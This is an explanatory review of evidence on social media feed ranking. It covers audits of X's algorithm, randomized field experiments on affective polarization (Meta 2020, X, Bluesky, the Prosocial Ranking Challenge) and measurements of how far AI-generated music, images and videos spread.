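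Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4o using ratings from the same project. They gave the model two examples and compared its ratings with the average human rating. The model was off by 0.95 points on average, while individual people were off by 1.07 from the average of the other raters. But this test can favour a model that matches none of the raters. Suppose three people rate a post's humility at 0, 0 and 6. The average is 2, so a model that answers 2 has an error of zero, even though nobody gave that rating. The three people are 3, 3 and 6 points away from the average of the other two, for an average error of 4.

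Some of the disagreement is systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, personal security and independent thinking, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they saw it in posts. Republicans were also more likely than others to see several values, such as humility and protecting nature. How well a feed matches a user's values can therefore depend on who reads the posts. If an environmentalist and a language model disagree about whether a post expresses concern for nature, an audit will use the model's answer, though the environmentalist's answer may better indicate whether the feed suits them.

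In the audit of X, random labeling errors would weaken the correlations, so the true mismatch could be stronger than −0.150. Errors that differed between the two feeds would be more serious, because they could create a mismatch that didn't exist. *Whose Values?* found that raters disagreed with the average about equally often for posts from the For You and Following feeds, which is some evidence against such errors. The comparison between Democrats and Republicans is less secure, because members of the two parties may see different values in the same posts. A single set of labels could then fit one party's reading better than the other's and distort the gap between −0.229 and −0.041.

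The researchers reduced the disagreement by asking each person 25 more questions about posts that had divided earlier raters. They combined the answers with the trained model's labels to predict how that person would rate other posts. This produced the correlation of 0.334, 66% higher than the correlation between two people. The predictions changed most for humility, caring and dependability, the values people disagreed about most. A feed that used this method could rank posts by the values each reader would see in them, but every reader would have to answer the questions first.

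## Field experiments that change the ranking

Audits can show that X's algorithm selects angrier political posts than a newest-first feed, but not how those posts affect readers. Field experiments can test this by randomly assigning users to different rankings. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the ranking, apart from chance and differences in who drops out.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, usually with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 points, which was about the average in one large experiment around the 2024 US election. Lower polarization may be good for a country, but it isn't the same as user value, because a feed can make people less hostile without showing them anything they wanted to see.

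### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed. Others cut back reshared posts, posts from politically like-minded sources, or political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on polarization and other political attitudes as robustly null. However, Gauthier and colleagues note that the newest-first feed substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less.

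The results suggest that ranking affects how much people use a platform but not what they think about politics. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises the newest-first experiment for not taking into account temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that misinformation normally makes up 6% of a ranked feed and 4% of a newest-first feed. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%, an experiment run at that time would find that ranking reduces misinformation. This criticism is about what people saw, so it doesn't by itself overturn the results on attitudes.

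Another objection is that the participants had already used ranked feeds for years. If the algorithm had influenced them early on, switching it off for a few weeks might not undo that influence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested this with X's ranked and newest-first feeds. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Of these, 76% were already using the ranked feed and 24% the newest-first feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

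Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the newest-first feed and 3,759 on the ranked feed. The researchers used the first group to measure the effect of switching the algorithm on, and the second to measure the effect of switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
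| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the switch had no effect. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents.

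Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of this. A small sample can't explain the difference, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain it. A browser extension copied the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds. Compared with the newest-first feed, the ranked feed had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. It also had 20% more posts with a conservative slant and 3% more with a liberal slant.

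People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. This changed their newest-first feeds too, since those show posts from followed accounts. By the end, posts by conservative accounts would have made up about 24% of their newest-first feeds, compared with 15% for people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from many of them. This may also explain why another experiment, in which people stopped using Facebook in 2018, did reduce polarization, since leaving the platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

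The explanation fits the data, but no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, which would have tested it directly. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were also slightly older and more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to the other one. About 85% of participants said they had mostly used their assigned feed, so the full effect of switching may be a little larger than the table shows.

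### Three purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed, so researchers there know exactly what the algorithm does. X and Meta don't let outsiders design their ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky that William Brady and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme accounts that post a lot.

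Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-ranked feed than in the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election. Both figures could be right if the larger one describes moral outrage or a combined measure. Nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts were political, so if the newest-first feed had the same share, a 57.3% increase would mean that political posts made up almost two-fifths of the engagement-ranked feed.

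Yet people on the engagement-ranked feed did not post, like or share significantly more or less than the others. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts. A ranker can still show such posts to everyone if a small, very active minority reacts to them, as in the model by Germano and colleagues, where a minority of sharers determines what everyone reads. This seriously weakens the claim that people see outrage because they personally choose it.

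The engagement-ranked feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party than it was, and misjudge how acceptable others found toxic posts. The university's two accounts contradict each other about the direction of the second error. In the press release, Brady says users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, but Kellogg Insight reports that they overestimated it. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Brady's remark that the result surprised his team, because he had earlier theorised that seeing more extreme posts makes people think others accept them.

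After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed did. They also saw less toxic content, but it isn't clear how much of this came from reducing the reach of extreme accounts. The press release says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, whereas Kellogg Insight says it did not assess content. If the feed demoted toxic posts directly, a drop in toxicity would be expected. Bluesky's users also lean left, and people who join a network known for letting them pick their own feed may dislike engagement ranking more than most people do.

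### Moving hostile posts up or down

A newest-first feed differs from a ranked one in many ways. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), by Piccardi and colleagues, describes a more targeted change. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feeds for ten days. The extension used a language model to detect posts with any of eight kinds of antidemocratic or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence, and moved those posts down for some people and up for others. Participants knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction.

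People who saw less hostility became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more became about 2 points cooler. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compared the size of these shifts with about three years of the usual change in American polarization. But a shift over ten days may fade soon, whereas the national trend has lasted for decades.

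The Decoder also writes that one group had hostile posts removed, but co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything" and only changed the order. The distinction matters for worries about censorship, though less for what people see, because few readers scroll far enough to reach a post near the bottom.

The Decoder reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, although an early draft of the study had found no significant change in likes or reposts. An earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues similarly altered exposure to toxic posts, and Stray and colleagues cite it as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. Both experiments suggest that a platform loses some engagement when it shows less hostile content.

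### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Two of the researchers who did the earlier work on toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Stalinski, later joined the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a much larger project led by Jonathan Stray at the University of California, Berkeley. It began as a competition in which researchers proposed new rankings and an expert panel judged them. Stray and colleagues then tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election.

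Participants installed a Chrome extension that sent the first few dozen posts on a page to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. Control users' posts went through the same server and came back in their original order. Every response took half a second so that the researchers would not mistake the effect of a delay for an effect of the ranking.

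Several of the rankings were forms of bridging, which means ranking up content that people on opposing sides both approve of, or that has traits thought to ease division. The five worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Google software, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same average but subtracted points for hostility.
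- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political or social issues with others on such issues that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
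- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed, and matched them to topics the person already saw.

The second ranking used this formula:

score = bridging − ½·rhetoric − ½·toxicity

The rhetoric score averages the scores for tactics such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and the toxicity score averages those for toxic language, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose an angry personal story scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for rhetoric and 0.3 for toxicity, while a polite question scores 0.4 for bridging and 0 for the others. Uprank Bridging ranks the story first, 0.6 to 0.4. With deductions for rhetoric and toxicity, the story falls to 0.2 and the question, still at 0.4, ranks first.

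Neither Uprank Bridging ranking used predicted engagement. They moved posts an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. A random shuffle would move them about 33%, so little of the platform's original order remained. But the platform had already picked those posts, probably for engagement. A ranking that searched the whole inventory for bridging posts might affect engagement quite differently.

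For Diverse Approval, the language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and a post counted as bridging if both scores were at least 3. The researchers did not systematically check these scores against real readers. This is a weakness because bridging in this sense depends on whether people on both sides would approve of the post.

### Who stayed in the experiment

The researchers screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit their final sample of 9,386. About 17,000 people had installed the extension, but many soon removed it, and the sample includes only those who kept it for at least a week. 5,700 people answered the survey before the election, and 3,739 answered the last one in January 2025.

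Treated and control users completed the surveys at about the same rate, so dropout probably didn't cause the differences between the two groups. But the people who remained were unusual. They used Chrome on a computer for at least 30% of their social media use, tolerated an extension that slowed their feeds by a second or two, and wanted the payment enough to stay. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

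The project ran for six months, but participants had a new ranking for only three to four months before the last survey in January. The two Uprank Bridging rankings started in early September and the other three in October. On Facebook, those three started on 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey opened. Stray and colleagues argue that users usually adjust to a change within about three months, so the effects they measured should last.

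### Small effects on polarization

The table gives the effect of each ranking compared with the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and the other columns show the change in minutes a day on each platform. Asterisks again mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
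| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Together, the rankings reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.05). The index combines the thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone fell by about 1.5 points, just short of significance at the 5% level. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so a fall of 1.5 points would reverse about two and a half years of that rise. Some of the fall appears to come from people feeling cooler towards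 their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

The researchers had ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. All five estimates point the same way, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the five rankings share one control group. If those 2,729 people happened to become a little more polarized, every ranking would appear to reduce polarization. Two studies from outside the project provide better support. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect on X, and an earlier experiment that asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side reduced the gap by about 1 point.

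None of the rankings significantly affected well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The lack of effect on news knowledge is odd for Add News, which was meant to inform people. Stray and colleagues also report that people became more trusting in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. On the survey's scale, 0 meant that most people can be trusted and 100 meant that "you can't be too careful", so their interpretation is correct only if they reversed the scale before the analysis.

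The evidence for bridging itself is weak. Uprank Bridging and Diverse Approval, the two rankings that relied on it most directly, had the smallest effects on polarization, and neither was significant. Adding a penalty for hostility nearly tripled Uprank Bridging's effect, but that difference could also be due to chance. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports another experiment in which a bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives, but only in some cases. Demoting hostile posts has better support so far, since it also worked in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

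### What the user experience score measures

The user experience score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The score comes from four questions about the previous two weeks. For each platform, participants reported whether they had had a meaningful connection with others, whether they had learned something useful or important, whether they had seen or experienced something that affected them negatively, and whether they had seen content they considered bad for the world.

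The combined score is closer to user value than a count of clicks, but it can fall for different reasons. Someone who lost touch with friends would have a worse experience by almost any standard, while someone who read a reliable report about a war might answer that it was bad for the world and affected them negatively, yet still be glad to have read it. Stray and colleagues had planned to report meaningful connections and other experiences separately, but combined them because all the questions came from the same survey. Separate results would show whether Add News pushed out posts by friends or brought in bad news.

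They suggest that news can upset people and that posts contradicting what someone believes can be unpleasant. Both rankings also filled part of the feed with posts from accounts the person hadn't chosen to follow. None of the four questions was about whether people liked the new ranking or wanted more posts like those it showed.

### Less time on Facebook, more on X

Four of the five rankings reduced time on Facebook and increased it on X, though not always significantly. Most changes were under half a minute a day, but participants didn't spend long on these sites on their computers. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" increased average time on X by about 16%, and "Diverse Approval" reduced it by about 17%.

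The reported increase of 0.32 minutes for X probably doesn't describe all five rankings. It is identical to the paper's estimate for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone, and the pooled figures for Reddit and for the three sites together also match their Uprank Bridging estimates. A simple average of the five X estimates is about +0.13 minutes. The mismatch is probably because the statistical model compares people on the same date only if they signed up at the same time and are equally far into their treatment. Control users got start dates to match the September rankings, so most people whose ranking began in October had no control users to compare with. The results for single rankings avoid this problem, and so do the survey results, which use a simpler model.

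The increase in time spent on X is still surprising for the rankings that show it, because if X ordered posts to maximise that time, almost any other order should reduce it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's own ranking isn't always the best one for its business. Another possible explanation is that X aims at something other than time, such as replies. The extension also recorded only computer use, so people who liked their new feed might have switched from reading X on their phones to reading it on their laptops, without using it more overall.

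### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things and compared them with different baselines:

| Experiment | Platform | Change | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta studies, 2020 | Facebook, Instagram | Newest-first feed; fewer reshares, like-minded sources or political adverts | Around the 2020 election | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
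| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down or up | 10 days | About 2 points down or up |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Five new rankings | 3 to 4 months by the last survey | About 1.5 points down |

The experiments that reduced polarization selected posts by their content or publisher. A newest-first feed uses neither. It removes some popular outrage but also brings back every angry post from accounts the person follows, so the two effects may cancel out. This would explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on X and Gauthier and colleagues did not.

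The results also conflict less than the last column suggests, because the effects are so small. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on changed their combined measure of partisanship and polarization by −0.004 standard deviations. Their p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035 either way, so "none detected" doesn't rule out an effect as small as the 0.027 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

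The amount of exposure also matters. Before the Challenge's rankings began, the median participant with recorded X use spent about 13 seconds a day on the site on a computer. The median for Facebook was under three minutes. Someone who does 40% of their scrolling on a laptop would also have seen an unchanged feed for the other 60%. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, changing the feed on every device would make them two and a half times as large for that person. The data give this only limited support. The effect on polarization stayed at 0.027 when the researchers excluded everyone who used X for more than five minutes a week, but it fell to 0.015 and was no longer significant when they excluded everyone who used X at all.

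Timing makes the comparison harder still. Three of the four rows in the table cover election periods, when people see more political posts and may hold firmer views about the parties. X also had a new owner by 2023, and any platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers.

### Why these experiments miss how creators respond

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of users, so creators had no reason to notice or change their tone. Suppose a politician has 500,000 followers and 50 of them are in the experiment. If the new ranking hides the politician's angriest posts from all 50, those posts lose 0.01% of their potential audience.

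If a platform used the experiment's ranking for everyone, the politician might lose much of the audience for angry posts and start writing calmer ones. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits from a platform-wide change for this reason, and because less polarized users tend to share less polarizing posts. The models of creators who compete for attention allow for a worse outcome. A producer could add an invented personal story to an attack to raise its bridging score, and a language model could do this for hundreds of posts. The six scores would then no longer identify the kind of post that helped in the experiment.

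Testing how creators adapt to a new ranking would require changing it for whole communities, as would testing the feedback between sharing and ranking. Reddit would suit such a test better than X because each Reddit forum has its own members and contributors, while a post on X can reach almost anyone. The test would also have to last long enough for creators to notice the change and try something new.

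### Whether user value costs engagement

The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper refers to reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is accurate for some of its rankings on X but not for most of them on Facebook. Across the three sites together, only Diverse Approval changed total time significantly, reducing it by about 18 seconds a day, or 4%. The effect of a less hostile feed on engagement therefore seems to be small and to depend on the platform. It may also depend on the method. X users in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues spent less time on the site when hostile posts were moved down, while X users given the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking spent more. The second group also saw more constructive posts near the top, which may have given them something else to read.

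People don't always prefer a less hostile feed. Add News reduced polarization as much as any other ranking in the Challenge but had the worst score for user experience. On Bluesky, however, people who saw less outrage enjoyed the platform more, and engagement ranking did not significantly increase posting, liking or sharing.

The clearest evidence that more engagement doesn't always mean more value comes from the Challenge's counts of likes, shares and similar actions. People given the Challenging Stereotypes ranking engaged about 11% more often than the average of roughly six actions a day, but reported worse experiences. People given Diverse Approval engaged about 9% less often, and their experience scores hardly changed. A company that tested both rankings by engagement alone would choose Challenging Stereotypes. Asking people about individual posts, as Milli and colleagues did, would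 show more directly what users lose from that choice, but none of these experiments measured value that way.

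## Measurements of how far AI-generated content spreads

The field experiments compared rankings, but they did not compare AI-generated posts with human ones. To learn how far AI content spreads, researchers have to answer three separate questions: how much of it people publish, how much of it feeds show and people watch or hear, and whether an AI item does better than a comparable human one. The answers can differ and are easy to confuse. For example, a music service can receive millions of AI songs that almost nobody plays, and a feed can contain many AI videos that each get fewer views than the average human-made one.

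In an early study from 2024, the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein described more than 100 Facebook pages that posted AI-generated images. Spammers or scammers ran many of these pages, and Facebook's feed recommended some of the images to people who did not follow the pages. The study showed that such images could reach a large audience. But DiResta and Goldstein chose the pages because they posted AI images, so the sample can't show what share of Facebook's posts were AI-generated, what share of views those posts received, or whether ordinary photographs would have reached as many people.

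### Uploads and listening on music services

Music services are a good place to compare supply with use, because they receive every track directly and count every play. Deezer, a French streaming service, has checked new tracks since January 2025 for traces that AI music generators leave in the audio. It counts only tracks made entirely by AI, so a human song with some AI-made parts doesn't qualify. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives these figures:

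| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | About 10% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | About 44% |
| July 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% at the June peak |

In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an October announcement from Deezer, Wendel (2026) again reports nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day and says that they exceed half of uploads on peak days. They may not exceed half on a typical day.

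Fully AI-generated tracks get 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company considers up to 85% of those streams fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads tracks and has bots play them to collect royalties. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* describes an American who pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with bots and hundreds of thousands of AI songs. If 85% of AI streams are fraudulent, plays of AI tracks by real listeners would make up 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams. With an older Deezer estimate of 70%, they would make up 0.3 to 0.9%.

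Apple Music reports a similar gap. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* quotes Oliver Schusser, the Apple vice president in charge of the service, as saying that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI" but that they get less than 0.5% of listening. TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* reported this as 0.5% of users, which is a different measure. If every user played 100 songs a week and a quarter of users each played one AI song, AI music would reach 25% of users but get only 0.25% of plays. Apple later wrote in a letter to the music industry, reported by 9to5Mac, that AI music gets significantly less than 1% of plays.

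AI music makes up 44% of uploads and 3% of streams, but the first figure covers only new tracks, while the second covers plays of everything on the service, including decades of famous songs. The gap therefore doesn't show that listeners reject AI music. A fairer comparison would be between new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown human artists, many of which also go unheard. Deezer says most of the AI tracks it receives are never played, but that figure would be more useful alongside the same figure for unknown human artists.

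Deezer also excludes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it credits its own measures for AI music's low share of streams. Its figures therefore indicate how much AI music people play when the service doesn't recommend it. They are little evidence of how a ranker trained on listening would treat AI music. Apple doesn't ban AI music, so its figure would be better evidence of listeners' tastes if its recommendations treated AI tracks like any others.

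Deezer's totals are also hard to match to its daily figures. The company detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or roughly 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 it reports. The difference could be AI tracks that Deezer found among older uploads.

Future figures will be harder to interpret. Deezer said in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it would remove AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has played for at least six months. Removing the unplayed tracks will raise the average number of plays per remaining AI track, even if people don't listen to more AI music.

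### AI songs in people's playlists

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of music streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The two percentages describe different groups, and people who move to Deezer may be unusual, but together the results suggest that many people have AI songs without knowing it.

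The 57% is compatible with AI music's tiny share of listening because a few tracks are enough to produce it. If everyone had 200 tracks and AI songs were scattered among them at random, AI songs would need to make up only 0.42% of all the tracks for 57% of people to have at least one. The share of people who have encountered AI content is therefore a poor measure of how much of it they consume.

If listeners avoid AI songs, the sound is probably not the reason. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% could not tell which was which. If the test required getting all three right, the 3% who succeeded were fewer than the one in eight expected from tossing a coin for each song. The score may have been this low because the songs misled people or because the test allowed "don't know" as an answer.

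Knowing that a song is AI-made seems to matter more. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, although 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes research by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, mostly because some people's views turned from positive to negative. These stated preferences may not predict what people do when a song they like turns out to be AI-made.

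### How detection errors distort the figures

Most measurements of AI content depend on detection software, whose errors matter most when AI content is rare. Suppose 5% of items are AI-made, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of human-made items. Out of 1,000 items, it would flag 40 of the 50 AI-made items and 19 of the 950 human-made ones. Only 40 of the 59 flagged items, or about 68%, would be AI-made. If 1% of items were AI-made, this share would fall to about 29%.

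Researchers who know the error rates can correct the overall share:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 5%. But the correction can't identify which flagged items are human-made, so comparisons between AI and human items remain inaccurate. If AI items got 50% more likes than human ones, the flagged items in this example would get only about 33% more than the rest.

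Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. With error rates that low, almost all the tracks it flags would be AI-made. But Deezer sells access to the detector, so these figures need independent confirmation.

Detectors do much worse on images from social media. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images posted on X, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. If 5% of the images in a feed were AI-generated, only about 16% of the images GPT-5-mini flagged would be AI-generated.

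The detectors also became less sensitive as image generators improved. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Its false alarm rate averaged 31%, and false alarm rates changed little over time. If the true share of AI images in a feed had doubled from 10% to 20% over that period, the share RINE flagged would have fallen from about 35% to 32%. A researcher who relied on such a detector without correcting for its falling sensitivity could report a slight decline in the share of AI images when it had doubled.

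These error rates may not apply to ordinary photographs, because all the real images in the test came from posts that someone had flagged for using them misleadingly. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may instead be mistakes in the researchers' labels, which disagreed with a manual check for about 9% of the AI images.

### What feeds show to new accounts

Kapwing, a video software company, has tried to measure exposure to AI-generated videos by opening new accounts and labelling the videos they receive. On YouTube, 104 of 500 Shorts (about 21%) were AI-generated. On TikTok, the figure was 59% in June 2026. The two results don't show a trend because they come from different platforms.

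A new account has no viewing history, so the ranker relies mostly on what is popular and on how the tester reacts to the first few videos. Someone who has spent years watching cookery videos may see far fewer or far more AI videos. If the 500 Shorts were independent random draws, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points. But a feed adjusts to the viewer's behavior, so lingering on one AI video can bring up others. A second account could therefore give a result well outside that margin.

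People labelled the videos by hand, and they can mislabel videos just as detection software can. If they recognised 80% of AI videos and mistook 2% of human ones for AI, the true share on YouTube would be about 24%. If they instead mistook 10% of human videos for AI, it would be about 15%. Errors in this range would not change the conclusion that a new account was shown many AI videos, but they would matter for comparisons over time. Kapwing sells tools for making videos and benefits from the publicity a striking figure brings, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the tests.

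The tests measure AI videos' share of the feed but not their share of new Shorts, so they can't show whether the ranker favours AI videos. With 21% of the feed, AI videos would be over-represented if they made up 10% of new Shorts, but under-represented if they made up 40%. The tests also count a video the viewer skipped after a second the same as one the viewer watched to the end.

An independent audit could deal with most of these problems by using many accounts with different histories, having several people label each video, and labelling a random sample of new uploads. Researchers could also ask volunteers to share what they see in their feeds, as in the audits of X, though this is harder for feeds that people mostly watch on their phones.

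### AI images and videos flagged on X

To find out whether AI posts do better than human ones, researchers need to compare similar posts. Two large studies do this with posts from Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers write notes about posts they consider misleading and other volunteers rate those notes.

Chrysidis and colleagues collected more than 150,000 pairs of a post and a note, 66,135 about images and 86,131 about videos, counting a post with two notes as two pairs. They used keywords and a language model to sort the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned. A miscaptioned post uses a real image or video in a misleading way, such as presenting a photo of an old flood as news. About 16% of the image pairs and 13% of the video pairs involved AI-generated material.

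The researchers added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month among posts of the same kind, image or video. They then calculated:

virality share = share of a category among viral posts / share of that category among all flagged posts

A value of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as among the rest. The averages were:

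| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

An AI image was therefore 56% more likely to go viral than the average flagged image, and an AI video 25% more likely than the average flagged video. These ratios are based on very few viral posts each month. The image data contain at most about 2,000 pairs a month on average, so only about 20 would count as viral. If 16% of flagged images are AI-generated, a virality share of 1.56 means that about five of those 20 are AI images, instead of three. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that the monthly values fluctuate for this reason, but AI images and videos were over-represented in most months.

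Virality share covers only the most viral posts. A category could produce more of these than other categories do and still do worse on average if most of its posts attracted no attention.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, compared averages instead. They studied 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with at least one note that other volunteers had rated helpful. A language model identified 6,024 of them (7.3%) as containing AI-generated content, based on the notes. The table shows how these posts compared with the other misleading posts, before and after adjusting for differences such as topic, tone, media type and the author's followers.

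| Measure | Direct difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +40% | +12% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |

The direct figures describe how AI posts performed, and the adjusted figures compare them with human posts that had similar measured traits. The adjustment can remove part of AI's effect. For example, if someone uses a generator to add a vivid picture to a claim they would otherwise have posted as plain text, the picture's effect on engagement is partly an effect of AI, but the adjustment attributes it to the media type.

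Much of the advantage in likes came with greater exposure. Dividing likes by impressions suggests that AI posts got only about 5 or 6% more likes per impression, with or without the adjustment. It remains unclear whether the likes led X to show the posts more or the added exposure led to more likes.

### Likes without discussion

Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that AI content spreads mainly through passive engagement, by which they mean likes. They count reposts and replies as active. They first put each kind of engagement on a common scale, where 0 is the month's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They then calculate:

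engagement index = reposts + replies − 2 × likes

A post gets −2 if its likes are one standard deviation above average and its reposts and replies are exactly average, and +2 if its reposts and replies are one standard deviation above average and its likes are average. AI-generated posts usually had lower values than miscaptioned ones, so they drew more likes relative to reposts and replies. Drolsbach and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because the direct advantage of AI posts was much larger for likes than for reposts.

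The index describes the mix of reactions, so it doesn't prove that likes caused the posts to spread. A post with a low value may still have attracted many replies. The mix matters because in 2023 X weighted a predicted reply far more heavily than a predicted like. If X's predictions reflected these reactions, the weights should have favoured miscaptioned posts over AI images with the same number of likes. The high weight on replies therefore probably doesn't explain why AI images did well on X.

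A like also doesn't show whether the person believed an AI picture, found it funny or admired how it looked. People who were fooled might regret liking it after they read the note.

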